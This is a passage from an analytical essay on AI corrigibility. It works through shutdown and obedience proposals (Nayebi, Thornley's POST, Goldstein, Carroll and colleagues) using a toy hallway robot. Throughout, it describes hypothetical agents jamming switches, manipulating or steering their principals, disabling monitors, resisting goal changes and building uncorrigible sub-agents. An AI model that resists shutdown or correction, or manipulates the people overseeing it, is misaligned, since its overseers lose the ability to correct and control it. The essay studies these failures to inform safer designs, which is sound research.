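The drop is large, but this test is much weaker evidence than the grid tasks. In the prompt for the transformed goal, Hudson told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to actually disable it. They may have just been following the instruction not to disable it, and Hudson did not test a prompt with only an instruction to leave the monitor alone. The experiment shows that these models can act on a description of the transformed goal. Hudson expects training on the goal to work more reliably than a prompt but has not tried such training on language models.

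Coherence arguments have little force against an agent with the transformed goal. At each moment it ranks its actions by a single number, but it cares about only one reward at a time, so it has no ranking over a whole series of trades by which the series could leave it worse off. It would sell the left half of the hallway as readily as the compensated robot would, because its score assumes that it would refuse order L.

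The robot would also accept a small reward to undo the transformation and return to its original goal. Hudson proves that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its own goal, because it receives each reward before any tampering could take effect, but for the same reason it has no incentive to keep that goal. Step 2 already assumes that the original goal will guide everything the robot does later, so returning to that goal doesn't change the prediction. If a stranger offered the hallway robot 0.05 units to go back, accepting would score 9.15 and declining 9.1. The penalty for creating incorrigible agents could prevent this, but only if the designers had included self-modification in the list of actions it covers.

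### Making deference outweigh everything else

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) leaves the agent with a stake in which orders it receives, but tries to make that stake too small to affect its behavior. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five scores: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. The weights, α1 to α5, decrease in that order, with gaps large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. The agent gets +1 for deference if it proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.

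For the hallway robot, suppose that task scores lie between −10 and 10 and that the weights are 110, 80, 60, 50 and 1. Acting without approval then loses 220. The most that the robot could gain in return is 120 for truthfulness, 50 for avoiding side effects and 20 on the task, or 190 in total. (Waiting already gets full marks for keeping the switch usable.) In general, if task scores lie between −B and B, deference wins when

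α1 > α3 + ½α4 + Bα5

Similar conditions protect truthfulness and low impact. Nayebi proves that, in a one-round game, an agent with such weights always waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth.

The robot would still rather receive order R, which is worth 3 units more. It would lose 120 units by lying, but nothing on truthfulness by making a true and carefully chosen remark. Nayebi relies on the side-effects score to discourage such manipulation, and in a version published in 2026 that score includes a penalty for changing the chance that someone switches the agent off. The hallway's designers could also penalize changing the chance of order L, but then the robot would have a reason not to mention that the left side slopes, which its principal might want to know.

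Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for deception and manipulation in 2015. They argued that such penalties leave the agent a motive to look for forms of influence that its designers failed to define, and compared this approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. The objection applies here, because if the robot found a way to influence its principal that none of the first four scores measured, it would use it to gain the 3 units.

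Nayebi also gives a guarantee for agents that act over many rounds, which allows for errors in the scores and in the agent's planning. One of its conditions is very demanding. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. The smallest safety margin must be larger than

2(α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + Bα5) × γ / (1 − γ)

One of the margins is always smaller than α4, and the sum in brackets is always larger than 4α4. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, and larger gaps do not help because the same weights appear on both sides. The agents in Hudson's grid tasks had a γ of 0.95 before they were transformed. Nayebi's guarantee for many rounds thus covers only agents nearly as short-sighted as Hudson's transformed ones.

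Nayebi calls the scheme lexicographic, but its weights are finite, so the robot is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer that satisfies all four axioms. Under strictly lexicographic preferences, the slightest loss of deference would outweigh any gain on the task, and such preferences violate continuity, as the candy-bar eater's do. Because the weights are finite, the robot will accept small risks. If a new tool would gain it 3 units on the task but had a 1% chance of acting without approval, the expected loss would be 2.2, and the robot would use the tool. A strictly lexicographic robot would refuse, but it might also spend all its time checking that its switch still worked. Soares and colleagues raise the same worry about an agent that puts preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else.

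Nayebi's agent also has a direct reason to keep its weights. Nayebi would build them in permanently, and the 2026 version adds a penalty if the agent changes them or gets a human to change them. If this is one of two side effects tracked in the hallway robot's score, changing the weights lowers the score by 25. A bribe paid in task units could raise it by at most 20, so the robot refuses. But the penalty is an average over all the side effects tracked. With ten of them, changing the weights would lower the score by only 5, and the designers would have to raise α4 above 200 to make the robot refuse every such bribe.

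## A robot with no preference between one order and another

Compensation works only if the robot values both orders exactly equally. Another design avoids this requirement by not comparing outcomes across orders. This robot keeps both rows of the obedience-valuing robot's table, but it has no preference between any outcome under R and any outcome under L, however good or bad they are.

### How a gap differs from a tie

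A preference gap, unlike indifference, persists when one of the options gets better. If someone adds 0.1 units to order R, the compensated robot will always choose R. The robot with a gap will still sometimes choose R and sometimes the other order, even if someone adds 100 units.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Someone may, for example, choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No three numbers could represent these choices, because pistachio's number would have to equal both mints' numbers, and mint with chips must have a higher number than plain mint. A large enough change to one option usually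 gives a person a preference. Thornley would choose pistachio if the mint had raisins in it, but no such change would give the robot a preference between one order and another.

The case for building a gap into an agent's preferences comes from theorems about shutdown. One result in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. Another is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to cause or prevent the pressing of the button. The first result and a related one by Soares and colleagues assume that preferences are complete, so dropping completeness is one way to avoid both.

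A gap in the robot's preferences also fits the principal's orders, which don't settle how one order compares with another. Thornley, commenting on LessWrong as EJT, suggested that a conditional goal may turn out to involve incomplete preferences when written as a ranking of outcomes.

### Trading one order for another

The gap exposes the robot to a money pump. Suppose a stranger controls the switch, and the robot is standing in the middle of the hallway under order R with a full battery. Call this situation A+. Situation A is the same except that the battery has one unit less charge, and situation B is the same as A+ except that the robot is under order L. The stranger makes two offers.

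| Offer | Robot gives up | Robot gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ (order R, 9 units) | B (order L, 6 units) |
| 2 | B (order L, 6 units) | A (order R, 8 units) |

The robot has no preference between A+ and B, so it may accept the first offer, and none between B and A, so it may accept the second. If it accepts both, it is back under order R with less charge, which it ranks as worse than where it started. If it tosses a coin over each offer, it ends up with A a quarter of the time, and a stranger who kept repeating the offers would eventually drain the battery. Unlike the fruit agent, which prefers every trade in its loop, the robot only lacks a preference against its trades. Even so, *Money-Pump Arguments* bases its case for completeness on a pump of this kind.

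Thornley's answer in *There are no coherence theorems* is the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. If the robot accepts the first offer, it turns down A+. It must then refuse the second offer and keep B, because A is worse than A+. The robot therefore ends with A+ or B, and it ranks neither below the other.

The rule violates decision-tree separability, since a robot may swap B for A if it has never been offered A+, but not if it has turned A+ down. Gustafsson objects that such resoluteness is irrational. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to an engineer, who only needs to know whether one can build an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it.

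The rule concerns only past choices, so it does not cover the same trades in the opposite direction. Suppose the robot starts with A, and the stranger offers B and then, if the robot accepts, A+. A robot that always keeps what it has will stay with A when it could have had A+, without breaking the Caprice Rule. To avoid this, it must also look ahead and notice that refusing B rules out A+, which it prefers to A.

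The problem is more serious when the principal controls the switch. Suppose the robot can block flips for free. The principal flips the switch to L after the robot has set off, and the robot allows it. Then the principal flips the switch back. If the robot allows this too, it will get 7 units under R because it has reversed twice. But by not blocking the first flip, it turned down 9 units under R, so the Caprice Rule requires it to block the second flip and go left for 5 units under L. The designers would have to specify that accepting an order from the principal does not count as turning anything down.

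Dropping the rule would not make the robot deferential either. If the robot is certain that order L is coming and that it can block the order, it must choose between an outcome under L and an outcome under R. It has no preference between those outcomes, and no loss of units from blocking would give it one. It will therefore block some of the time, even if blocking uses up 100 units.

### Thornley's proposal for shutdown

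Thornley's own proposal is about when an agent shuts down, and it relies on the agent's uncertainty to avoid such random resistance. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, including everything it does and encounters before it shuts down, and its length is the number of time steps in that life. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

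Suppose that, within each length, the agent wants only paperclips. It can allow its shutdown, or resist by giving up the paperclip it would have made in the first time step.

| Option | Paperclips if it shuts down after one step | Paperclips if it shuts down after two | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

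An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley argues that an agent with POST will instead be neutral: it will not give anything up to make one trajectory length more likely than another. The agent compares the options within each column, and in both columns allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip.

The argument has two main steps. First, whatever a competent agent does, it gives every possible length some probability, so even the choice between allowing and resisting shutdown is a choice between lotteries over the same possible lengths. Second, an agent with no preference between some outcomes will not give anything up to change their probabilities. Thornley imagines an ice cream shop that gives you a free flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you will not pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

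Resisting nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power, so Thornley expects this reasoning to apply in nearly every case. It does not rule out an agent building a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the best site. It can also fail when the agent learns something from surviving. An agent that resists and survives may conclude that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2, and then neither option is better in both columns. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort to resist would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make very little effort.

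### From shutdown times to orders

POST does not itself cover orders, so applying the idea to them is a further step. In a footnote, Thornley credits Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues with observing that one could use similar conditions wherever an agent should have preferences within each context but none between contexts. Orders are an obvious candidate for this approach, with each order treated as a separate context.

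Suppose the hallway robot gives both orders nonzero probability whatever it does, and compares its options given each order. The order is what the switch reads. Jamming the switch and steering the principal each use up 2 units.

| Plan | Given order R | Given order L |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch and the principal alone | 9 | 6 |
| Jam the switch at R | 7 | 4 |
| Steer the principal towards R | 7 | 4 |

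The entry of 4 in the second row is for the unlikely case where the jam fails and order L gets through. Leaving things alone is better in both columns, and would be for any fee above zero. The obedience-valuing robot would have given up as much as 1.5 units to secure order R. The neutral robot also won't give up 0.1 units to tell the principal that the left side slopes, though the principal might like to know.

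Orders are harder to handle than shutdown in two ways. First, a robot that has received order L still has to act on it, whereas an agent that has shut down has nothing left to do. Second, the robot obeys only if its ranking under each order is right. Thornley considers POST easy to train partly because it keeps an agent from resisting shutdown almost regardless of what the agent wants within each length. A gap between orders similarly keeps the robot from interfering with which order it gets, but a robot that preferred the wrong end under both orders could also satisfy the gap condition.

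The other difficulty is the number of cases. Over ten time steps, an agent can shut down at ten different times, but if the order can be R or L at each step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of orders. The designers could treat each sequence as a separate context or group sequences by their final order, but grouping makes some outcomes comparable that the original design might have kept incomparable. For instance, a robot whose sequences are grouped this way prefers staying under R to being switched to L and back, since it ends under R either way and the switches waste 2 units. It would therefore give up as many as 2 units to prevent them.

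### Settling choices between lotteries

Neutrality settles a choice between two plans only when one is at least as good as the other under every order. Suppose the robot's receiver is broken, and an order counts as given even if the robot doesn't hear it. Without a repair, the robot always goes right, which is worth 9 under order R and −1 under order L. Repairing the receiver for 2 units changes these values to 7 and 4. The repair is worse under R and better under L, so neutrality does not settle whether to make it.

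For such cases Thornley derives a stronger condition called Neutrality+. In its version for orders, let X_c be what plan X leads to given order c, and let u_c be the robot's utility function under that order. The robot chooses the plan with the highest total

Σ u_c(X_c)

This sum does not include the probabilities of the orders. Repairing the receiver totals 11 and leaving it broken totals 8, so the robot repairs it. It would do so for any fee below 3.5. The robot that values obedience has the same limit when the orders are equally likely, while the indifferent agent described by Soares and colleagues would give up nothing.

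Adding a constant to every value under order L raises every plan's total equally, so the constants k(c) no longer matter, even to a robot that can influence its orders. But multiplying the values under L by ten would change some choices. With the gap, the designers therefore don't have to decide whether obeying R is better than obeying L, but they still have to decide how much a unit under R counts against a unit under L. Thornley does this through training. In the hallway, the trainer would offer two gambles that each make R and L equally likely, one with an extra unit if the order is R and the other with an extra unit if it is L. If the robot is indifferent between them, meaning that any improvement to either gamble would make the robot choose it, then a unit counts equally under both orders.

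Once the exchange rate is fixed, the robot can compare any two plans that give both orders some probability. Thornley points out that such an agent has complete preferences over all the options it will face in use. The gaps in its preferences appear in training, where it has to choose between different lengths, and they then affect how it compares lotteries.

The remaining choices are between plans that do not allow the same orders. Checking how each plan does in every possible circumstance, and counting gaps as ties, gives poor results in general. One of Thornley's critics used a similar standard to argue that an agent that has A, and is offered B and then perhaps A+, makes a mistake if it keeps A. If the second offer comes, the agent could have had A+, and if not, it would have had B, which is no worse than A. Thornley answered that a plan is dominated only if the agent prefers the whole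 lottery that another plan leads to. As an example of the standard's poor results, suppose three circumstances are equally likely, and three plans lead to the following orders and units.

| Plan | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | R, 9 | L, 6 | R, 8 |
| Y | R, 8 | R, 9 | L, 6 |
| Z | L, 6 | R, 8 | R, 9 |

X beats Y in the first circumstance, and in the other two the orders differ, so X is never worse. Likewise, Y beats Z in the second circumstance, and Z beats X in the third. An agent that counted gaps as ties would have the fruit agent's cyclic preferences, even though all three plans give the same chances of the same outcomes. Thornley proves a stronger version, in which each of six plans beats the next with a probability of two-thirds and the last beats the first. With more circumstances, the probability can be as close to 1 as one likes. Thornley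 concludes that the agent should have no preference between lotteries unless they have exactly the same possible lengths.

### Tiny probabilities

The robot's behavior therefore depends heavily on whether a probability is zero or just very small. The robot sometimes jams the switch, whatever the fee, if jamming rules out order L completely, but it never does so if jamming leaves order L one chance in a billion. Thornley argues that a competent agent will not assign a probability of zero to a length that it considers possible under some other action. If it did, no later evidence could change its mind, and it might accept a bet in which it would lose everything if wrong and gain nothing if right. This is a good argument about ideal reasoners, but a real robot that rounded very small probabilities down to zero could go back to jamming at random.

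The sum also gives full weight to an order that is very unlikely. Suppose order L has one chance in a million, and the robot can use 1 unit to clear the left side of the hallway, which would save 3 units on a trip left. Clearing changes the values from 9 and 6 to 8 and 8, so the total rises from 15 to 16 and the robot clears the hallway, even though this will almost certainly waste the unit. The designers can prevent this by making a unit under L count for a millionth of a unit under R. Thornley notes that one can choose exchange rates that make the agent behave as if it had any given probabilities. But the rates are then fixed, so if the principal announces that order L has become as likely as order R, the robot will still not clear the hallway.

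Max Harms raised a different objection about small chances in a review of earlier work on corrigibility. Suppose an AI always prefers not to influence its off switch. Nearly anything it does might slightly change the chance that someone presses the switch, so it might fail to act even when told to rescue a child from a burning building. If it would accept some small chance of influencing the switch, Harms asked, where is the threshold, and doesn't having one suggest that the AI has a utility function after all?

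A neutral agent avoids the paralysis, because rescuing the child is better for each possible shutdown time and the agent ignores how its choice affects the likelihood of those times. It has no threshold either, which is a drawback. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that works for its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. It will then make another $100 unless someone shuts it down first. The chance of that shutdown is 1% if it works legally and 99% if it steals. Working legally brings in $100 on average and stealing only $3, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley replies that the agent at least lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about breaking the law.

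Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, on which you should keep the money because you will be better off with it whether or not you go to jail. That argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley anticipates a comparison like this and answers that it applies only to someone who cares whether they go to jail, whereas the agent has no preference between a short life and a long one. So the agent makes no mistake by its own ranking. But the user can still lose out, and Thorstad points out that the user's loss has no upper limit, since a longer life could let the agent do any amount of additional good.

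### A broken axiom besides completeness

The neutral robot also violates independence. Suppose that if a coin lands tails, the principal will order R while the right side of the hallway is blocked, and the robot will get 0. If the coin lands heads, the hallway will be clear, and the principal will order R with a 20% chance and L with an 80% chance. The robot could then give up 1 unit to steer the principal and reverse these chances.

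Once the coin has landed heads, the robot will not steer the principal, because steering would give it 8 and 5 instead of 9 and 6. Before the toss, however, it considers its average result given each order. If it plans to leave the principal alone, the coin will have landed tails in most cases of order R, and its average given R is 1.5. If it plans to steer after heads, more cases of order R will be good ones, and its average given R is about 3.6. Its average given L falls from 6 to 5, but the total of the two averages still rises from 7.5 to about 8.6. Before the toss, the robot would therefore like to commit itself to steering after heads. Mixing the same chance of tails into both options has reversed its preference.

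Thornley acknowledges this problem, which Soares and colleagues had called "managing the news". It also appeared in the version of utility indifference they analysed. The problem is dangerous only if the agent can bind itself in advance, and Thornley expects doing so to use resources. In the hallway, the robot would give up at most about 0.5 units to be able to commit. Thornley also thinks the agent would usually bind itself by whichever method used the fewest resources, without trying to hide it, so people could notice and shut it down. Since the robot has complete preferences over the choices it faces in use, the axiom people will see it break is independence.

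### Whether the gap is really there

Harms doubts that such an agent has incomplete preferences. Harms argues that someone who chooses ice cream by tossing a coin prefers whichever flavour the coin picks. On this view, an agent's preferences are the pattern in its choices, so the Caprice Rule is part of what the agent prefers.

Harms recovers a complete ordering by making the rejected alternatives part of each outcome. "Order R with 8 units" becomes "order R with 8 units, having turned down order R with 9", which ranks below "order L with 6 units, having turned down order R with 9". A robot that follows the Caprice Rule then looks like an expected-utility maximizer whose utility depends on its history, though Harms admits that many details would need to be filled in. Harms also finds the reliance on history odd. If the robot had turned down order L with 7 units, it could no longer choose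 order L with 6, and it is unclear what it should do if it could not remember what it had turned down.

Thornley agreed that one can always redefine outcomes so that the axioms hold, but denied that the two kinds of agent are the same in practice. When nobody is trying to money-pump it, an agent with a gap will always choose A+ over A and will choose at random between either of them and B. An agent that ranked just these three outcomes by utility could not do this. Thornley also argued that preferences over outcomes enriched with rejected alternatives would be harder to train reliably, and that an agent whose choices depend on history might be odd but did not seem difficult to build. Harms conceded two technical points, including that the simple money pump against intransitive preferences needs completeness.

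Harms's description fits the hallway numbers but explains little. It must give "order R with 9 units, having turned down order L with 6" the same utility as "order L with 6 units, having turned down order R with 9". If the battery gains a unit, both descriptions change and their utilities have to match again. One can choose utilities that match in every case, but a gap covers all the cases with one rule. That matters for training because a system has to extend what it learns to new cases. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train the gap directly by penalizing agents that keep choosing trajectories of the same length.

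Harms's practical objection is harder to answer. Suppose an AI with Thornley's preferences wants to make paperclips quickly by building a second AI on an unsecured server in Singapore. Building one that shares its neutrality about shutdown takes 99,000 keystrokes, while a simple paperclip maker takes 55,000. The AI builds the simple one because it is quicker, not because it intends to resist shutdown, and by the time anyone notices, the stop button is useless. Thornley answered that the AI would not use any resources to hide what it was doing. One could also train it to prefer being corrigible, in Harms's sense, when choosing between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. But Harms replied that training an AI to build only corrigible helpers would run into the difficulties that Thornley's proposal was meant to avoid. Harms's objection seems right as far as it goes, since having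 no preference about when it is shut down removes only one of the AI's motives for causing trouble.

### Orders as context

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also argue for incomplete preferences, but for the human's rather than the robot's. Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually require people to pick one. Someone who finds two answers incomparable may pick one today and the other tomorrow. An AI that assumes complete preferences will take this inconsistency as a sign that the person is somewhat irrational. This matters because, in the paper's version of the off-switch game, a robot always defers to a fully rational human, but may not defer to an imperfectly rational one unless it tracks its uncertainty about what they want. Letting people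 say that they cannot compare two answers removes one false sign of irrationality.

Benavoli and colleagues handle orders differently, by treating the shutdown instruction as a context on which preferences depend. The human prefers the robot to shut down if the instruction is to shut down, and to stay on if it is not. They show that a robot can't be both useful and willing to shut down if its utility is one number for its response to the instruction plus another for the task, with neither depending on what the human has said. In the hallway, for example, if the utility of reaching an end under an order were f(order) + g(end), the utility of going right would exceed that of going left by g(right) − g(left) under both orders, so the robot would go to the same end whatever the principal said.

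Benavoli and colleagues then give the instruction lexical priority, so that no gain on the task can justify evading a shutdown. They give up continuity, whereas Thornley gives up completeness. Lexical priority prevents a robot from trading obedience for units, but it does not determine how the robot compares obeying one order with obeying another. A hallway robot that put obedience first and units second would rank obeying R and obeying L equally on obedience, and the units would break the tie, 9 to 6. It would therefore still steer its principal towards R unless its designers also counted steering as disobedience.

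## A principal who wants different things on different days

In the hallway example, each new order replaced the last one, but people also give orders about their later orders. Suppose a principal tells her kitchen robot on Monday to serve vegetables every evening and ignore any request for cake, then asks for cake on Tuesday. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which Alice asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

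The robot's own preferences can be consistent here, but telling it to obey her doesn't settle what to serve, because she gave both orders. To compare possible rules, suppose that by her Monday wishes, vegetables on Tuesday evening are worth 10 units and cake is worth 0. By her Tuesday wishes, vegetables are worth 2 and cake is worth 8.

| Rule | Tuesday's dinner | What the robot may gain by influencing |
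|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest order | cake | what she asks for each day |
| Honour the earlier binding order | vegetables | what she orders first, and whether she makes it binding |
| Weigh her wishes equally across times | vegetables, by 6 to 4 | how strongly she wants things |

### Latest orders and binding orders

If the robot follows the latest order, its principal can always correct it, but she can't use it to hold herself to a plan, the way Strotz's savers used Christmas clubs. Harms lists as an open question why a corrigible agent should put today's command above yesterday's. One answer is that she usually knows more by the later date. On Tuesday she can remember Monday's order and deliberately take it back, whereas on Monday she could only guess what she would want on Tuesday. Courts apply a similar principle when they favor a later law over an earlier one that conflicts with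 it. But this answer is weak in the cake case, because on Monday she predicted the request and said what to do about it, and she may have learned nothing since then except that she now wants cake.

A better reason to follow the latest order is that a binding order can turn out to be a mistake. If the principal's doctor tells her on Wednesday to avoid raw vegetables for a while, a robot that honours Monday's order will keep serving them even if she tells it to stop. One compromise is for the robot to wait before acting on a new order. If she asks for cake on Tuesday, she gets it on Wednesday if she still wants it. This protects her from a passing craving but still lets her make a lasting change. The delay has to be short, because a robot that took ten years to respond to a correction would hardly be corrigible.

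The rules also differ in when the robot can gain by steering her, and by how much. Suppose it is an obedience-valuing agent and cake takes 1 unit less work than vegetables. Under the latest-order rule, talking her into cake saves it 1 unit that day, and it has to persuade her again the next day. Under the binding rule, it has no reason to influence her later requests, because they don't matter, but if it can get her to give a binding order for cake at the start, it saves 365 units over a year.

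Weighing her Monday and Tuesday wishes together gives the robot a different motive, which is to change what she wants on Tuesday. With equal weights, vegetables score (10 + 2)/2 = 6. If the robot could make her value Tuesday's cake at 20, cake would score (0 + 20)/2 = 10. If it instead helped her enjoy vegetables on Tuesday as much as she had hoped to on Monday, vegetables would score (10 + 10)/2 = 10. The rule ranks these two kinds of influence equally, although she asked for something like the second and tried to guard against the first. The rule also needs a common scale for Monday's and Tuesday's values, which her orders don't provide.

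### Instructions that run in a circle

Suppose the principal has an apple and 30 coins and orders the fruit agent's three trades, one a day from Monday to Wednesday, at 1 coin each. She ends the round with an apple and 27 coins. If the robot scores 10 points for each order it carries out, it gets 30 points, the most possible.

The robot loses nothing by its own ranking, so a coherence argument gives it no reason to change. Whether the principal has lost anything depends on what she wants. If she cares only about what she ends up with, an apple and 27 coins is worse than an apple and 30 coins by each day's ranking. But if she enjoyed having a different fruit each day, the 3 coins may have been well spent, like the money Grace's traveller spends on a trip to Paris. The robot can't tell which is true from her orders alone, but it could find out by telling her that she has paid 3 coins and has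 an apple again.

Bare obedience does not require the robot to warn her. If she heard the warning and told it to keep the apple, it would get the same 10 points it would have got for the swap. If its designers gave it 0 for a day without orders, it would even have a reason to keep quiet, since the warning might lead her to stop giving orders. Harms's broader idea of corrigibility does require a warning, because the agent's aim is to help its principal notice and correct mistakes, and she can't correct a pattern she hasn't noticed. If she understands what is happening and wants to continue, the agent should continue.

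A warning should also leave the decision to the principal. In one of Harms's stories, an agent worries about its principal getting drunk on Friday nights. It considers drugging him to change the habit, and expects he would be glad afterwards, but decides to explain its concern instead. He tells it he won't stop, and that it should be even more reluctant to change his values without his consent.

Harms also discusses a principal who, on Monday, would like his Tuesday self to want to want to exercise, but who doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should ignore the Monday wish and follow the principal's instructions, even if the principal's mistrust is unjustified. An AI that aimed to do what the principal wanted might manipulate his Tuesday self to satisfy the Monday wish. Another participant in the discussion replied that someone with such mixed feelings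 would want the AI to ask before doing anything. Harms answered that the principal's confusion need not confuse the AI, and that an AI confident it knows better than its principal might not stop when told to.

Harms accepts that an agent may follow an explicit command to help its principal acquire certain values. The distinction is therefore between what the principal says and what the AI thinks the principal wants. This helps when a wish and an instruction conflict, but the principal in the vegetable example gave two explicit instructions. Harms's view that an updated instruction should prevail suggests that the agent should follow her later instruction, which was for cake, though Harms has not fully explained why.

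### Averaging over changing selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is about decisions that will change what a person values, such as the choice of a career. Pettigrew proposes judging each option by a weighted average of the person's utilities at different times. With one present self and one future self, an option's value is

w₀ × u₀ + w₁ × u₁

where u₀ is its utility to the present self, u₁ is its utility to the self the person will have become, and the weights w₀ and w₁ add up to 1. Suppose someone now values a career in law at 4 and one in medicine at 6. A lawyer's training would lead them to value law at 10, and a doctor's training would lead them to value medicine at 7. With equal weights, law scores 7 and medicine 6.5, so they should choose law, although they now prefer medicine.

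Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, proposes building corrigible AI on this idea. In Goldstein's example, an AI values each paperclip at 1 and has made 500 of them. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more paperclips. If it lets people give it a new goal, it will make 500 staples and value each at 10. The last row below adds a case where the AI would value each staple at only 1 under the new goal.

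| Choice | Value by present goal | Value by future goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch to staples worth 10 each | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| Switch to staples worth 1 each | 500 | 500 | 500 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would compare 1,000 with 500 by its current goal and refuse both changes. The averaging AI accepts the first but refuses the second, and in general it accepts only if each staple is worth more than 3. Goldstein recognizes that people would have to offer the AI a "sweeter" goal than its current one, meaning one that gives it more utility for similar work, and suggests starting AIs with fairly dull goals to leave room for this.

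The AI would also want a goal that assigns higher values even when nobody has offered one. It could spend its time working out how to make itself value each paperclip at 10, or manipulate people into making the change. Pettigrew saw a similar problem for people, since simple averaging can favour whichever career is best at making them like it.

Goldstein's first fix gives less weight to sweeter goals. It develops Pettigrew's suggestion that a future self should count for less the more its values differ from the present self's. To make the AI indifferent between keeping its goal and switching to staples worth 10 each, its present goal needs a weight w such that

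500w + 5,000(1 − w) = 1,000

This gives w = 8/9. If staples are worth 100 each, w rises to 98/99. With these weights, the AI gains nothing by seeking a goal with a higher payoff.

This is close to utility indifference. Goldstein considers averaging more general than the shutdown-button version, but Holtman's version covers any change of reward function. Holtman's version also works when the new goal is worth less to the AI than the old one. A principal who has made a mistake may well want that kind of change, to replace an ambitious goal with a modest one. Goldstein's weights may fail in this case. If each staple is worth less than 2, no weights between 0 and 1 bring the average up to 1,000, so the AI will still resist.

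The second fix uses averages only for actions that take little effort, measured for example by computing power. The AI judges high-effort actions by its present goal alone. If redesigning itself would take a great deal of computing, it would count only the paperclips lost. If people offered it the new goal, accepting would take little effort, so it would use the average and accept. People could therefore control changes of goal by making the ones they want easy and the others hard.

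But some manipulation is easy. Suppose a casual remark would raise the chance of a switch to staples, worth 10 each, from 0 to 1%. The AI's average would rise from 1,000 to 1,017.5, so it would make the remark even if that meant making 17 fewer paperclips. Goldstein calls this "low grade manipulation" and suggests using both fixes together, but notes that many easy steps can add up to a hard one and admits that the ideas for measuring effort are still sketchy.

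Goldstein's AI gives no weight to goals it used to have, because giving them weight would limit how far people could change it. This makes sense for an AI that should accept correction. But a robot that treated its principal's past selves the same way would ignore on Tuesday what the principal wanted on Monday, and serve cake. The averaging rule doesn't itself determine whether past selves count, and the principal's two orders imply opposite answers.

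### Whose evaluation should count?

Carroll and colleagues study this problem for AI systems that can change what people want. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI's action affects the next state of the world and one fixed reward function scores each step. In their version, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the person also has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the AI takes action a when the world is in state s, the probability of the next pair of states is

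T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, so the same dinner can be worth 0 under one θ and 8 under another. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

Including θ in the description of the outcome doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to choose which cognitive state's evaluation to use at each step. Similarly, including the order didn't settle the numbers in the hallway robot's table.

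Two examples show why the choice is hard. In the first, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first exposure at −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further one at 100. An AI that maximizes Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. In the second, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. If an AI helped him become one, he would hate it and score each further step at −10. An AI that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him anyway.

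Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at each step | rewards making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | ignores earlier objections completely |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | can lock in old wants, or make Derek an unhappy poet |
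| Natural shifts reward | the ones the person would have had without the AI | can still make Derek a poet, and gives up on improving his wants |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how their wants develop | often allows only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | the person's now, for one step only | permits harmful influence that pays at once, and limits what the AI can do |
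| Privileged reward | one that the designers consider correct | someone has to choose it, and it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | all the ones the person could come to have | often allows only doing nothing |

Planning over a shorter period does not reliably solve the problem. Suppose the kitchen robot could make its principal love cake in one day, at a loss of 10 units of satisfaction, and she would then be 2 units more satisfied each day. The robot would do this only if it planned more than five days past the first. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where a person has two cognitive states and cannot return to the first, an AI maximizing real-time reward will influence the person if this raises their long-run average satisfaction and the AI plans far enough ahead. But clickbait gets attention immediately and loses the user's trust later, so an AI that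 plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt at a safer rule. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing:

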